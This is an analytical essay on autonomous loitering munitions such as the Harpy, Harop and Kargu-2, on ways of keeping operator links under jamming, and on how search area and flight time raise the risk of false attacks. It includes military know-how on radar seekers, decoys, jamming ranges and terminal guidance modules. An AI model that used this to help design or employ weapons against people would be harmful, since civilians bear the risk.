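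This sensitivity makes the box harder to enforce. By the rule of thumb for radio horizons, a munition at 1,000 metres has a line of sight to a five-metre antenna almost 140 kilometres away, far outside any box described so far. The seeker measures only direction, so the software has to work out distance. From 1,000 metres up, over flat ground, a radar 10 kilometres away lies 5.7 degrees below the horizontal. If the seeker's measurement could be off by 2 degrees either way, the radar could be anywhere from 7 to 15 kilometres away. The munition can narrow this range by taking bearings from several points or by flying closer until the angle steepens, but the radar may go silent before it finishes.

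When a signal matches and its source appears to be inside the box, the munition dives. IAI says it can dive vertically. If nothing matches, it keeps circling until the window closes or the fuel runs out. Designers and planners must decide in advance what happens to an unused warhead, for instance that the munition destroys itself over empty ground.

### Endurance and range

Published figures for the Harpy's endurance differ, possibly because they describe different models. IAI promises "longer range and extended loitering" but gives no figures in its current brochure. Palladyne AI, an American firm, gives up to nine hours on its page about the weapon. Shelby Smith, whom Jensen (2020) quotes in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives nine hours for the newer Harpy NG. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives 2.5 hours and more than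 300 miles (about 480 kilometres), compared with 4.5 minutes and 55 miles for the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars.

IAI discloses more about two related weapons, the Harop and the Mini Harpy, in *HAROP* (2025) and *MINI HARPY* (2025). Everything in this table is the manufacturer's claim.

| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it homes on | Radar signals | Camera and infrared image | Both |
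| Endurance | No figure | 9 hours | 1 hour in the brochure, at least 80 minutes on the website |
| Range | No figure | No figure | 100 km |
| Human control | Fully autonomous | Operator in the loop, can abort | Operator in the loop, with full autonomy as an option |

The Mini Harpy shows why endurance figures should be treated with caution. Janes reported 120 minutes when IAI announced the weapon in 2019. At its listed speed of 200 knots, the munition takes 16 minutes to fly 100 kilometres, so an hour's endurance would leave at most 44 minutes to search at that distance.

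Nine hours is a long time to rely on a picture of the ground drawn up before launch, whatever the seeker's quality.

### What the signal does not reveal

A match shows only that something is transmitting pulses like those in the library, not who owns the transmitter or what is near it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, so a library entry for an S-300 radar describes equipment on both sides of the front. Planners can keep a Harpy from attacking their own radars only by drawing the search box where they have no such radars, or by leaving that type of radar out of the library.

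Whether the weapon could attack a civilian radar depends on how narrowly the analysts wrote the entry. Airport radars commonly work between 2.7 and 2.9 gigahertz, so the entry above would exclude them. But many military radars change frequency to avoid jamming and detection, and a narrow entry misses them. If planners widen it to run from 2.7 to 3.5 gigahertz, the airport radar's frequency qualifies, and only the timing of its pulses rules it out as a target. The problem is harder when an air force uses a civilian radar to direct its fighters, because the radar may then be a lawful target but its signal is the same as it was in peacetime.

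Defenders can set up a decoy, a cheap transmitter that copies a real radar's pulses. It passes the munition's test, and the munition will dive on it. If a box holds one radar and four decoys, all equally likely to draw each munition, it takes three munitions on average to hit the radar. Because the defenders choose where the decoys stand, they have some influence over where warheads land inside the box. Brookings cites a United Nations research institute's warning that false data could send a munition away from its target, or even back to where it was launched.

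The design offers the least protection when a real radar stands next to a hospital. The seeker correctly identifies the radar but cannot detect the hospital, because a radar truck emits the same signal fifty metres from a ward as it does in an empty field. Only the protected list can prevent the strike, and it will not include a field hospital that medics set up after launch.

Designers planned from the start for crews that switch off their radar. The munition then loses its target but stays overhead, so the crew must either leave the radar off or risk being hit. The museum makes this point about Tacit Rainbow, which would have done its job either by destroying radars or by keeping them off until the attackers had passed. Air Power Australia calls it a "harassment weapon" for this reason. Switching off therefore protects the radar and everyone near it, but leaves the sky undefended. Designers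 must also decide whether the munition should climb away or continue to the radar's last computed position if the signal stops during the dive. If it continues, it is attacking coordinates instead of a signal, and something else may be there if the radar truck has driven off.

### Did the weapon need to be autonomous?

IAI sells a partial solution, the Harop, which flies and searches by itself for up to nine hours while an operator watches through its camera, controls the attack and can abort it. IAI lists the benefit as "avoiding collateral damage" and uses nearly the same phrase for the Mini Harpy. IAI thus admits that a person looking at the target can catch something that the weapon alone may miss. In the hospital case, an operator with a working video feed would at least see the building.

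The Mini Harpy weakens the usual argument for removing the operator, which is that radars transmit too briefly for a person to react. Boaz Levy, then the head of IAI's missile division, told Janes that the company designed the munition for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. IAI nevertheless promised operators control "up to the last moment", including the power to stop an attack at any stage. Such brief transmissions required automatic detection, but a munition can lock on by itself within those seconds and still let a person stop the attack.

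The remaining issue is the communications link, which the Harop's operator needs. IAI claims in its brochure that the Harop overcomes communication problems through "immunity to GNSS jamming", but GNSS is satellite navigation, and a munition that keeps its position under jamming may still be unable to send images to its operator. Israel's experience thus supports autonomy for strikes beyond the reach of a reliable link, but gives no reason for it where a link holds. IAI makes the same distinction by offering full autonomy on the Mini Harpy as an option, which leaves the choice to the customer.

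The comparison between the Harpy and the Harop is limited because the Harop also attacks tanks, command posts and supply depots, which are harder to recognize than a radar's pulses. IAI may have kept an operator on the Harop partly because software could not reliably identify such targets when the weapon was designed. If so, the Harpy lacks an operator because its targets were simple enough to recognize without one, and nobody had to show that it needed to work without one.

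### Combat use

The brochures claim "unmatched mission success in combat" for both the Harpy and the Harop without naming a war. Public evidence of combat use is stronger for the Harop. A Harop reportedly destroyed a Syrian air-defence vehicle in May 2018, and Azerbaijan used Harops in its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Brookings credits loitering munitions with removing Armenia's older air defences, after which Azerbaijan could attack tanks and other heavy equipment with little interference. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops, while India said it had struck air-defence radars in Pakistan. Both were wartime claims by interested governments, and neither establishes whether an operator approved each dive.

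The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) lists a Harpy among the arms that reached the Tripoli government's forces in breach of the embargo, and dates its identification to 6 April 2020. The entry does not describe how it was used. Because the Harpy has no operator in the loop, its mode of attack is less uncertain than the Harop's, but what it was sent to attack, and within what limits, is unknown.

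### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The same UN report made the Kargu-2 famous. This small quadcopter, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, dives on its target and explodes. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander fighting the Tripoli government, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that robots might have begun killing people on their own.

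The panel described only how the weapons were programmed. It did not state that any of them attacked while disconnected or that anyone died as a result. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, makes the second point in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). The sourcing is also hard to check. A footnote to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, policy papers, the panel's own analysis and social-media commentary. Commentators dated the attack to March 2020, but the panel says only that it came after an offensive that began on 27 March, and its table records that the Kargu-2 was identified in Libya on 27 May.

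STM denied the account. Its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia. Ismail Demir, who then headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish forces' procedure for giving the final order left no room for such an attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an interest in denying it. STM's own marketing advertised onboard machine-learning software that could respond to targets including a "person". That is consistent with Guleryuz's statement, because a drone may be able to attack alone without anyone having used it that way.

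Specialists disagree about whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya. In James Vincent's article for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Zachary Kallenborn thought that the report "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could be used that way but saw no proof that it had been. Kallenborn added that the question may never be settled, because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same under software control as under manual control. The evidence supports the conclusion that the drone could attack autonomously and the suspicion that it did, but not the claim that the first autonomous killing took place in Libya.

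The Harpy is a poor guide to what such a drone would do. As Kallenborn put it, a child in the street does not carry a high-powered radar in a backpack, but image-recognition software may mistake the child for a soldier. Fighters, unlike radars, can also be wounded or try to surrender. Nasu points out that the law forbids attacking them then, and he doubts that image processing can recognize many such cases. The fighters in the UN report were retreating, which is when soldiers are most likely to be wounded or trying to surrender.

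### Why both sides cite the Harpy

Supporters of advance authorization cite the Harpy because it has been in service for decades under limits that a commander can set. It attacks equipment, inside an area that people choose, and only for as long as its fuel lasts. Smith, quoted by Jensen, suggests that such limits may offer control "without the need for human monitoring". Even the ICRC's proposals for new law partly support this view. In its 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints, the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest, for instance by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, a description that fits an air-defence radar well.

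The same statement shows why critics also cite the Harpy. The ICRC also asks that use be limited to situations where no civilians are present, and that human supervisors be able to step in and switch the weapon off. Nobody can switch off a Harpy in flight if its maker's description is accurate, and its seeker cannot tell whether civilians are nearby. To critics, the Harpy proves that governments already buy weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and that the dispute is over how far the practice spreads.

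The two sides disagree mainly about which part of the Harpy's record applies to other weapons. Its long service is evidence that software can recognize a narrow class of signals, and perhaps that planners can find places where a radar is the only thing to hit. It is weak evidence about how such weapons would perform in crowded areas, because there is almost no public account of what Harpies struck or missed. Brookings suggests that governments might try to limit loitering munitions to their original anti-radar role. It also considers having an operator approve or deny each target, but objects that this would make the weapons less useful where jamming blocks communications, which is where armies most want them.

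## Can the link be kept so that advance authorization is not needed?

Carey, who would govern drones with geographic and time limits, concedes in his Lieber Institute post that jamming cannot cut an operator off from a fiber-optic drone. He still argues that approving each strike "cannot be the primary safeguard". Whether he is right depends on how many drones can keep a link, at what range, and at what price.

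### A cable instead of a radio

Most small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. A fiber-optic version carries a spool of bare glass fiber, thinner than fishing line, between its frame and its munition. The fiber unwinds as the drone flies and settles on the ground behind it, so the drone does not have to drag it. An onboard converter connects the camera and flight controls to one end of the fiber, and the other end plugs into the pilot's control unit. The fiber carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone.

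A fiber-optic drone has no radio receiver, so a jammer cannot affect it. Hills and the horizon do not block its signal, and devices that warn troops by picking up drones' radio signals cannot detect it. Pilots can even fly it into a hangar to look for vehicles, a Ukrainian commander says in Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025).

Russia first used fiber-optic drones in large numbers in its Kursk region in August 2024. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* credits them with helping to make Ukraine's position there unsustainable. At the time, both armies were looking to AI guidance to overcome jamming. According to the Kyiv Independent, Russian engineers turned to cable, which kept a pilot in control, because autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more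 expensive hardware.

The range has grown quickly. In April 2025 the same Ukrainian commander had mostly 10-kilometre spools. By January 2026 most units worked at 15 to 25 kilometres, and some crews were learning to fly 40 to 50, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Ptashka smashes strike quadcopter records* describes a model that reaches nearly 50 kilometres.

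A longer cable reduces the payload a drone can carry. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and a longer one needs stronger motors and a bigger battery, which add more weight. Channel 24's *Нові FPV-дрони "Української бронетехніки" дістають ворона на відстані до 25 кілометрів* describes a drone with a 25-kilometre range that weighs 8.5 kilograms and carries a 1.5-kilogram warhead.

It also leaves almost no time to search from the air. The Hera, a Ukrainian model with 30 kilometres of fiber, cruises at 60 kilometres an hour and stays up for at most 28 minutes, according to UA.News' *SkyForce has introduced its new Cronus and Hera fiber-optic FPV drones*. At that speed it covers 28 kilometres, so the battery runs out before the cable does. A crew can send such a drone to a vehicle that someone has already spotted, but the drone cannot circle over a field until a hidden radar transmits. Crews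 can also set ambushes, as Russian crews often do with the Knyaz Vandal, a fiber-optic drone with a range of up to 40 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

The fiber can also snag or break, and a kink in the winding ruins the spool. Crews told Ukrainska Pravda about whole deliveries of defective drones, which they had fetched under fire. Fiber-optic drones are slower and less agile than radio models, so they are easier to shoot down. Spent fiber glints in the sun and can lead the enemy back to the launch point.

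### What the cable costs, and how much of it there is

The Hera's smaller counterpart, the 25-kilometre Cronus, sells for 102,000 to 136,000 hryvnias, roughly 2,000 to 3,000 dollars. Fiber now accounts for much of the cost of such drones. The price of high-quality fiber has risen from about 4 dollars a kilometre to nearly 30, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), which summarizes the *Financial Times*. The head of one Ukrainian manufacturer said the cable for a 30-kilometre drone can cost nearly 1,000 dollars. 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber* (2026) gives a much smaller rise, from 2.33 to 5.83 dollars for Chinese fiber, possibly because its figures include ordinary grades that break when bent tightly. Drone makers are bidding against data centres for the same factories' output.

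Ukraine received 374,000 fiber-optic drones through its state purchasing agency in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received more than 92 percent as many again, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026). Even so, an officer told Ukrainska Pravda in January that they made up no more than 15 percent of the drones along the front.

Equipping every drone this way would strain the supply of suitable fiber. Ukraine plans to build at least 3 million FPV drones in 2026 and Russia 3.5 million. At 25 kilometres each, these drones would need about 160 million kilometres of the bend-resistant grade of fiber that suits them. Vyriy, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted in EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*, put yearly capacity for that grade at about 90 million kilometres before the full-scale war. Carey is right that cable cannot protect the link for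 most drones at present, although the obstacle is the supply and price of one grade of fiber rather than jamming.

### Moving the transmitter closer

A second drone can improve a radio link by repeating the signal from nearby. In the earlier example, the jamming was 25 times as strong as the operator's signal ten minutes into the flight. Suppose a relay with the same power flies 3.3 kilometres behind the munition, as far from it as the jammer is. The relay's signal and the jamming then reach the munition equally strong. The link from the operator to the relay is weaker and limits the whole chain. The relay is 13.3 kilometres from the operator and 6.7 kilometres from the jammer, so the jamming there is four times as strong as the operator's signal. Radio designers can cope with a factor of four far more easily than with 25. A relay flying high also has a line of sight over the ridges and the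 horizon that would block the crew's own antenna.

Some relays also carry the attack drones. WarBirds, a Ukrainian company, has a bomber that drops small quadcopters up to 37 kilometres out and then repeats their signals, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Ukrajina nasazuje nové drony*. The company's development director said ordinary radio control reaches about 30 kilometres. This method requires a second, larger aircraft that must stay in the air until the last quadcopter has struck. If the enemy shoots it down, every drone that depends on it loses contact.

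A mesh network spreads that risk by letting many drones pass signals to one another. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that the equipment is expensive and the video often arrives late. During a three-second delay, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 50 metres, so an operator may approve an attack on a place the truck has left. Some crews use mobile-phone networks instead, but these cover only some areas and are easier for the Russians to jam.

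Better coordination would restore some links without new equipment. Kyiv Independent and a Ukrainian commander quoted by a Washington think tank both describe Ukrainian units jamming one another's drones because many teams work in the same sector without agreeing on who switches on which equipment.

### Satellites and the people who own them

A satellite link almost entirely removes the limit that the horizon sets on range, and a Starlink terminal costs about 300 dollars. For these reasons, some makers now prefer satellite links to fiber. Ukraine depends heavily on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink service, for strikes on Russian supply lines beyond the reach of short-range drones.

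Ukrainian units say that since 10 November 2026, after a similar episode in October, the service has cut off drones flying faster than 100 miles (161 kilometres) an hour over Russian-held territory. The drones can still attack trucks, but Russian air defences shoot down more of them on the way, and one pilot said hitting a target often takes more drones.

The cause is disputed. The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026) reports that SpaceX told a reporter nothing had changed. UNN's *Restrictions on Starshield's operation in Ukraine* reports a Ukrainian diplomat's statement that the company had blamed a technical problem. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had said in October that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits, and President Trump denied making the decision. Whoever is right, people who are not fighting in the war can cause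 a satellite link to fail, and a Ukrainian commander cannot plan around that as he can around a jammer.

Starlink does not work over Russia itself. HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, does, and Ukrainian teams have used it there to hunt ballistic-missile launchers, according to a person Mint cites. These launchers move and hide, like the radar in the opening example, and people often cite them to argue for weapons that search on their own. But each HiSKY mission needs specialists on hand, so crews will probably use it only for their most valuable targets.

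### A person picks the target and the weapon finishes

A drone can lose its link near the target, because a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellites and vehicle-mounted jammers protect the last few hundred metres around the target. Ukrainian companies therefore sell modules that take control of the drone only for the final approach. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how crews use one of these modules, the VGI-9.

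The pilot enters a code before the mission and flies the drone by radio, watching a display of signal strength against noise. If jamming begins, he switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The drone has no permission to attack while it is out of contact. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on, and the software steers the dive. If the link holds, he can still adjust the drone's course, for instance toward thinner armour.

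A similar module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot can lock on from outside that range. Fiber used to be cheaper than onboard guidance, but at recent prices 25 kilometres of it costs more than 700 dollars, while the module costs 50 to 100.

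CSIS puts the success rate of drones at 70 to 80 percent with such guidance and 10 to 20 percent without it. Several interviewees from the military and industry agreed on these figures, but some of them make the modules, and the study describes no trial with comparable targets. It also puts the rate for highly skilled pilots without guidance at 30 to 50 percent, so guidance would multiply their success rate by only 1.4 to 2.7. The benefit can be clearer in individual cases, such as that of a pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), who said he could not have hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance.

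Under this design, a person finds and identifies the object and decides to attack it. The software carries out the strike, and nobody can abort it if the link is gone. At 60 kilometres an hour, the weapon covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so the pilot's judgment is at most that old at impact. A commander's advance authorization may be hours old. The pilot's judgment will be older if the lock works from farther away. Another kit in Bondar's study can fly on alone for up to 3 kilometres, or three minutes at that speed, which is long enough for a bus to stop beside the target.

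The same hardware can also search. The maker of that kit is developing a version that flies into a specified zone without communications and attacks what it finds there. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) expects operators to guide a drone to an area, where it would look for a target by itself if contact fails. In that case, the operator has set an engagement box but nobody has chosen the target.

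It is hard to tell from outside which of these a given drone does. The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine flies by Starlink, has a target lock. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment says in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that all systems now in use keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) reports that the Hornet can apparently identify targets automatically, but that the AI's exact role is very difficult to establish.

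### Where a link is impossible and where it is expensive

| Way of keeping control | Reach | Cost | Main failure | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber-optic cable | Usually 15–25 km, nearly 50 at most | Up to 1,000 dollars of fiber for 30 km | Fiber breaks, or the battery runs out | Target and abort, until impact |
| Relay or carrier drone | About 37–50 km | A second aircraft | Enemy shoots down the relay | Target and abort, while every hop holds |
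| Mesh network | Grows with the number of drones | Expensive radios | Late video | Target and abort, from an old picture |
| Satellite | Wherever the provider offers service | About 300 dollars for a Starlink terminal | Speed caps, steep dives | Target, and abort until the dive |
| Last-stretch guidance | Final 0.4–3 km, added to another link | 50–100 dollars | Software loses the target or hits the wrong part | Target, but often not abort |

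Within about 25 kilometres, which covers much of the drone zone in Ukraine, jamming does not force anyone to authorize attacks in advance. A crew can use fiber-optic cable for its most important targets and cheap final-approach guidance for the rest. From 25 to 50 kilometres, relays and long spools of fiber still work, but each strike costs more and carries less explosive. Beyond 50 kilometres, a commander needs a satellite service whose owner allows the mission to keep the link. Distance alone does not rule out a human pilot, however. Bondar reports that operators of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, steer its final approach mostly by hand against targets more than 1,250 kilometres away, although officials would not tell her how they keep in contact.

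A shortage of pilots is a better reason than distance to authorize attacks in advance. A fiber-optic drone needs a pilot for its whole flight, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cites a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv that saw Russian units still relying on radio drones because they lacked trained operators. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, describes a Ukrainian unit that assigns a whole raid to one operator to save manpower. An army short of pilots may delegate target selection even where all five links work.

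Last-stretch guidance helps only if someone has seen the target before the link fails. A fiber-optic drone can wait in ambush for a target, but only within reach of its cable. A long-endurance drone with a satellite link could search farther out while an operator watches, unless the enemy disrupts the satellites or the provider withdraws the service. A crew hunting a radar that may transmit once in three hours, with no satellite service and no cable or relay that reaches far enough, must either authorize the attack in advance or leave the radar alone.

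## Do the limits grow as weapons fly longer and sense farther?

A crew hunting such a radar needs a munition that can stay in the air for hours. The longer it can fly, the more ground and time one authorization could cover. In theory this coverage grows very fast, but in practice it depends on how the munition searches and what boundaries the commander sets.

### Reach grows faster than the ground searched

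A munition that flies at speed v for a time T can get to any point within a distance vT of its launcher. The area of that circle is π(vT)², so doubling the flight time quadruples it. The period in which something on the ground could change doubles too. Multiplying the two gives

area × time = πv²T³

Doubling a munition's flight time can make what the commander has to vouch for up to eight times as large, because it can quadruple the reachable area and the commander has to vouch for that area over twice the time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a munition with one hour of fuel can reach 31,400 square kilometres, about the size of Belgium, and one with two hours can reach 126,000.

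Eightfold is an upper bound, because no sensible commander would authorize attacks across the whole circle and because one munition's sensor covers only part of it. Search theorists describe a sensor by its sweep width, an idea from the naval searches of the Second World War. *Modelling Maritime SAR Effective Sweep Widths for Helicopters in VDM* (2023), a paper on rescue at sea, defines it as

W = ∫ p(x) dx

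where p(x) is the chance of detecting an object at a sideways distance x from the aircraft's path. If a camera detects every truck within 500 metres on either side, and half of those between 500 metres and a kilometre, its sweep width is 1.5 kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour it sweeps 150 square kilometres an hour. Doubling the flight time only doubles the ground swept, and so does doubling the sweep width with a better camera.

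In nine hours this camera sweeps at most 1,350 square kilometres, just over half of a 50-by-50-kilometre box. If software picks the path in flight, the commander still has to vouch for the whole box, because nobody knows beforehand which parts the munition will search. If planners fix the route and its timing, the commander must vouch for each strip only around the time the munition passes over it. The commander's task then grows in proportion to flight time. However, a munition on a fixed route cannot linger over a promising spot, and it will miss a vehicle that arrives after it has passed.

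A fixed route does much less to limit what might set off a radar-hunting munition, because its seeker can pick up a signal from anywhere in the search box. The box's area multiplied by the hours of search is therefore a fair measure of what might trigger it.

### How many false triggers to expect

A false trigger is an object outside the target class that the software accepts as a match. A rough estimate is

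expected false triggers = look-alikes per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × error rate

A look-alike is anything similar enough to the target to be hard for the software to tell apart, and the error rate is the share of look-alikes that the software wrongly accepts. Suppose that one look-alike appears each hour in every 1,000 square kilometres and the error rate is 5 percent. For a box of 100 square kilometres watched for one hour, the estimate is 0.005 false triggers per mission, or one in every 200 missions. For a box of 2,500 square kilometres watched for nine hours, it is about 1.1 per mission. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the whole 225-fold difference comes from the larger area and longer time.

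These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the munition senses the entire box continuously. That assumption is reasonable for a radar seeker but too pessimistic for a camera.

A one-way munition cannot make 1.1 false attacks because each attack uses up the munition, as Jacques notes in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*. The relevant risk is the chance that the one trigger it acts on is false.

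Suppose the box holds a radar that transmits at random times, once every three hours on average, and the software recognizes 95 percent of its transmissions. The munition dives on the first object it identifies as the radar, correctly or not. The table gives the chance that the munition attacks a wrong object within nine hours, assuming the same look-alikes and error rate as before.

| Box | Radar in the box | No radar in the box |
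|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 2,500 km² | 28% | 68% |

When the radar is there, the munition usually finds and attacks it early, so the size of the search box matters more than the length of the time window. A long window is most dangerous when the intelligence was wrong and there is no radar, because the munition then flies until it attacks a look-alike or runs out of fuel. Sending more munitions also makes more than one false attack per mission possible. If twenty of them carry the same software, a look-alike that fools one will probably fool others.

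### How the commander's picture ages

Article 36 (2016) argues that, in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer operation always mean less human control. It argues that time matters because people and objects may enter or leave the area in ways nobody could anticipate, and because the commander's intent may change after launch.

A simple model treats this as a steady hazard. If there is a 10 percent hourly hazard that something important changes, the chance that the picture still holds after t hours is

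e^(−0.1t)

That gives 90 percent after one hour and 41 percent after nine. A commander who requires at least 90 percent has 63 minutes from when scouts last saw the ground. If their report was 20 minutes old at launch and the flight takes 18, the munition has 25 minutes left to search.

Real hazards arise less evenly than the model assumes. A market opens at eight, and a planned infantry advance can make a previously safe box unacceptable at a known minute. Planners can close the window before events they know about, so the model is useful for unscheduled changes.

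Information about a larger area also goes out of date faster. If the 10 percent hazard applies to 100 square kilometres, and changes happen independently in each such square, a box of 2,500 square kilometres has 25 times the hazard. The chance that nothing important has changed in the box after an hour is then 8 percent. The real chance would be higher because changes tend to cluster, as when a moving front crosses many squares at once. Even so, a commander cannot honestly vouch that a box of that size is free of surprises. He can vouch at most that surprises will be rare, or that the software will tell them apart from the target.

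Article 36 also worries that as weapons fly longer, armies could come to treat a day's search over a whole district as a single attack that a commander judges once. The law of war requires people to judge each attack but sets no maximum size or duration for one.

### Bode and Watts on existing weapons

Formulas show that the limits could grow, but they don't show that armies let them grow. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international security, looked for evidence in existing weapons. Their *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) examines 24 loitering munitions from ten countries, including the Harpy, the Kargu-2, the American Switchblade and the Russian Lancet-3, as well as the fighting in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. A companion volume, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), gives the details of each weapon.

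Of the 24 munitions studied, makers designed three mainly to attack radars, eight to attack armoured vehicles, and 13 to attack soldiers and light vehicles. Makers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in cities. All 24 appear to navigate by themselves to some degree, and at least eight appear to have software that recognizes targets. Some makers also launch small munitions from other aircraft, which moves the area they can reach forward. After the American company Kratos launched a Switchblade from one of its drones, its officials said this extended the munition's useful range "by orders of magnitude".

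Most makers say an operator approves each strike, but Bode and Watts argue that this control may be "more nominal than meaningful". As munitions fly farther and longer, operators know less about where, when and against whom they will use force. Soldiers close to the front may also have little time to question a target the software suggests.

Their study gives range and endurance for several weapons used in Libya and Ukraine, from which one can calculate the upper bound described above.

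| Munition | Range | Endurance | Area within range | Area × endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 | 10 km | 15 min | 310 km² | 80 km²-hours |
| Kargu-2 | 10 km | 30 min | 310 km² | 160 km²-hours |
| Drone40 | 20 km | 60 min | 1,260 km² | 1,260 km²-hours |
| KUB | 40 km | 30 min | 5,000 km² | 2,500 km²-hours |
| Lancet-3 | 40 km | 40 min | 5,000 km² | 3,400 km²-hours |

The Lancet-3 flies less than three times as long as the Switchblade 300, but its bound is more than 40 times as large, mostly because of its range.

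These figures do not show steady growth. The Harpy, one of the oldest designs, can fly for hours by most accounts, while many of the infantry munitions developed since about 2010 fly for less than an hour. Bode and Watts have better evidence that the target class has widened, from radars to vehicles to people, and that makers now sell these weapons for use in cities as well as open country.

That change raises the number of look-alikes in the formula for false triggers, rather than the area or the hours. Suppose a munition searches for soldiers in a town where 100 look-alikes appear per square kilometre each hour. With the same 5 percent error rate, searching one square kilometre for 15 minutes yields an expected 1.25 false triggers. That is more than a nine-hour search of 2,500 square kilometres would yield in the earlier landscape.

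### How strong is the evidence?

Bode and Watts worked from brochures, government statements and press reports, and acknowledge the weaknesses of these sources. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics. STM, for instance, stopped advertising an autonomous mode for the Kargu-2 after the UN report on Libya, and Bode and Watts think it probably changed its wording rather than the drone.

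They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether armies use the autonomous functions that some munitions seem to have. They have no data on the geographic boxes and time windows that commanders set, or on how often operators reject a suggested target. They infer that control may be nominal from the weapons' design and from research on other systems, such as the American Patriot air-defence batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The inference is reasonable, but it does not establish how loitering-munition crews behave.

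Later publications give it limited support. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from a Dutch peace organization, agrees that users of newer weapons may not always know exactly where and when an attack will happen. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, repeats the point that munitions that normally need human approval appear able to attack without it, but it cites Bode and Watts, so it is not independent confirmation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-class munitions among weapons that can already choose and attack targets "under defined conditions", which confirms the capability but not that the conditions are widening. The group recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that officials know where a system is likely to fail. Test results of that kind could supply the error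 rate needed for the false-trigger estimate.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) disputes the broader picture, arguing that much of the autonomy now in use covers only the "last mile", as a fallback when interference cuts the operator's control. Such weapons do not search vast areas for targets, it argues, so the remaining concerns are mostly about reliability and mistaken targets. That matches the Ukrainian modules that only finish a pilot's attack. But the argument describes current use, and one maker of such modules is already developing a version that searches.

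Bode and Watts want governments to limit how long and over how large an area such weapons may operate. They also propose that a munition deactivate or destroy itself when it loses contact with its operator. Applied strictly, the second proposal would rule out the advance authorizations that armies want for jammed areas, no matter how small an area each one covers.

### When longer flight can mean tighter control

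Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, two drone researchers whom Bode and Watts cite, see loitering time as a benefit because it gives soldiers longer to decide when and what to strike. They suggest this may help soldiers tell combatants from civilians better than they can with mortars or rockets. That argument is strongest while an operator has a link to the munition. Without a link, the munition can use the extra time only in ways that someone programmed, such as looking at each target twice.

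A second look can greatly reduce false triggers. If its errors were independent of the first look's, a 5 percent error rate would fall to 0.25 percent, and the 1.1 false triggers expected in the large box would fall to 0.06. But a truck that resembles a radar from the north may also resemble one from the east. If the software repeats its mistake half the time, the error rate falls only to 2.5 percent and the expected false triggers to about 0.6. A second look also makes the munition miss more real targets.

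Better sensors can narrow the target class and reduce errors, but keeping the estimate at 0.005 while moving from the small box for one hour to the large one for nine would require cutting the error rate from one in 20 to one in 4,500. Designers may instead use the improvement to recognize more kinds of target, as the history that Bode and Watts trace suggests.

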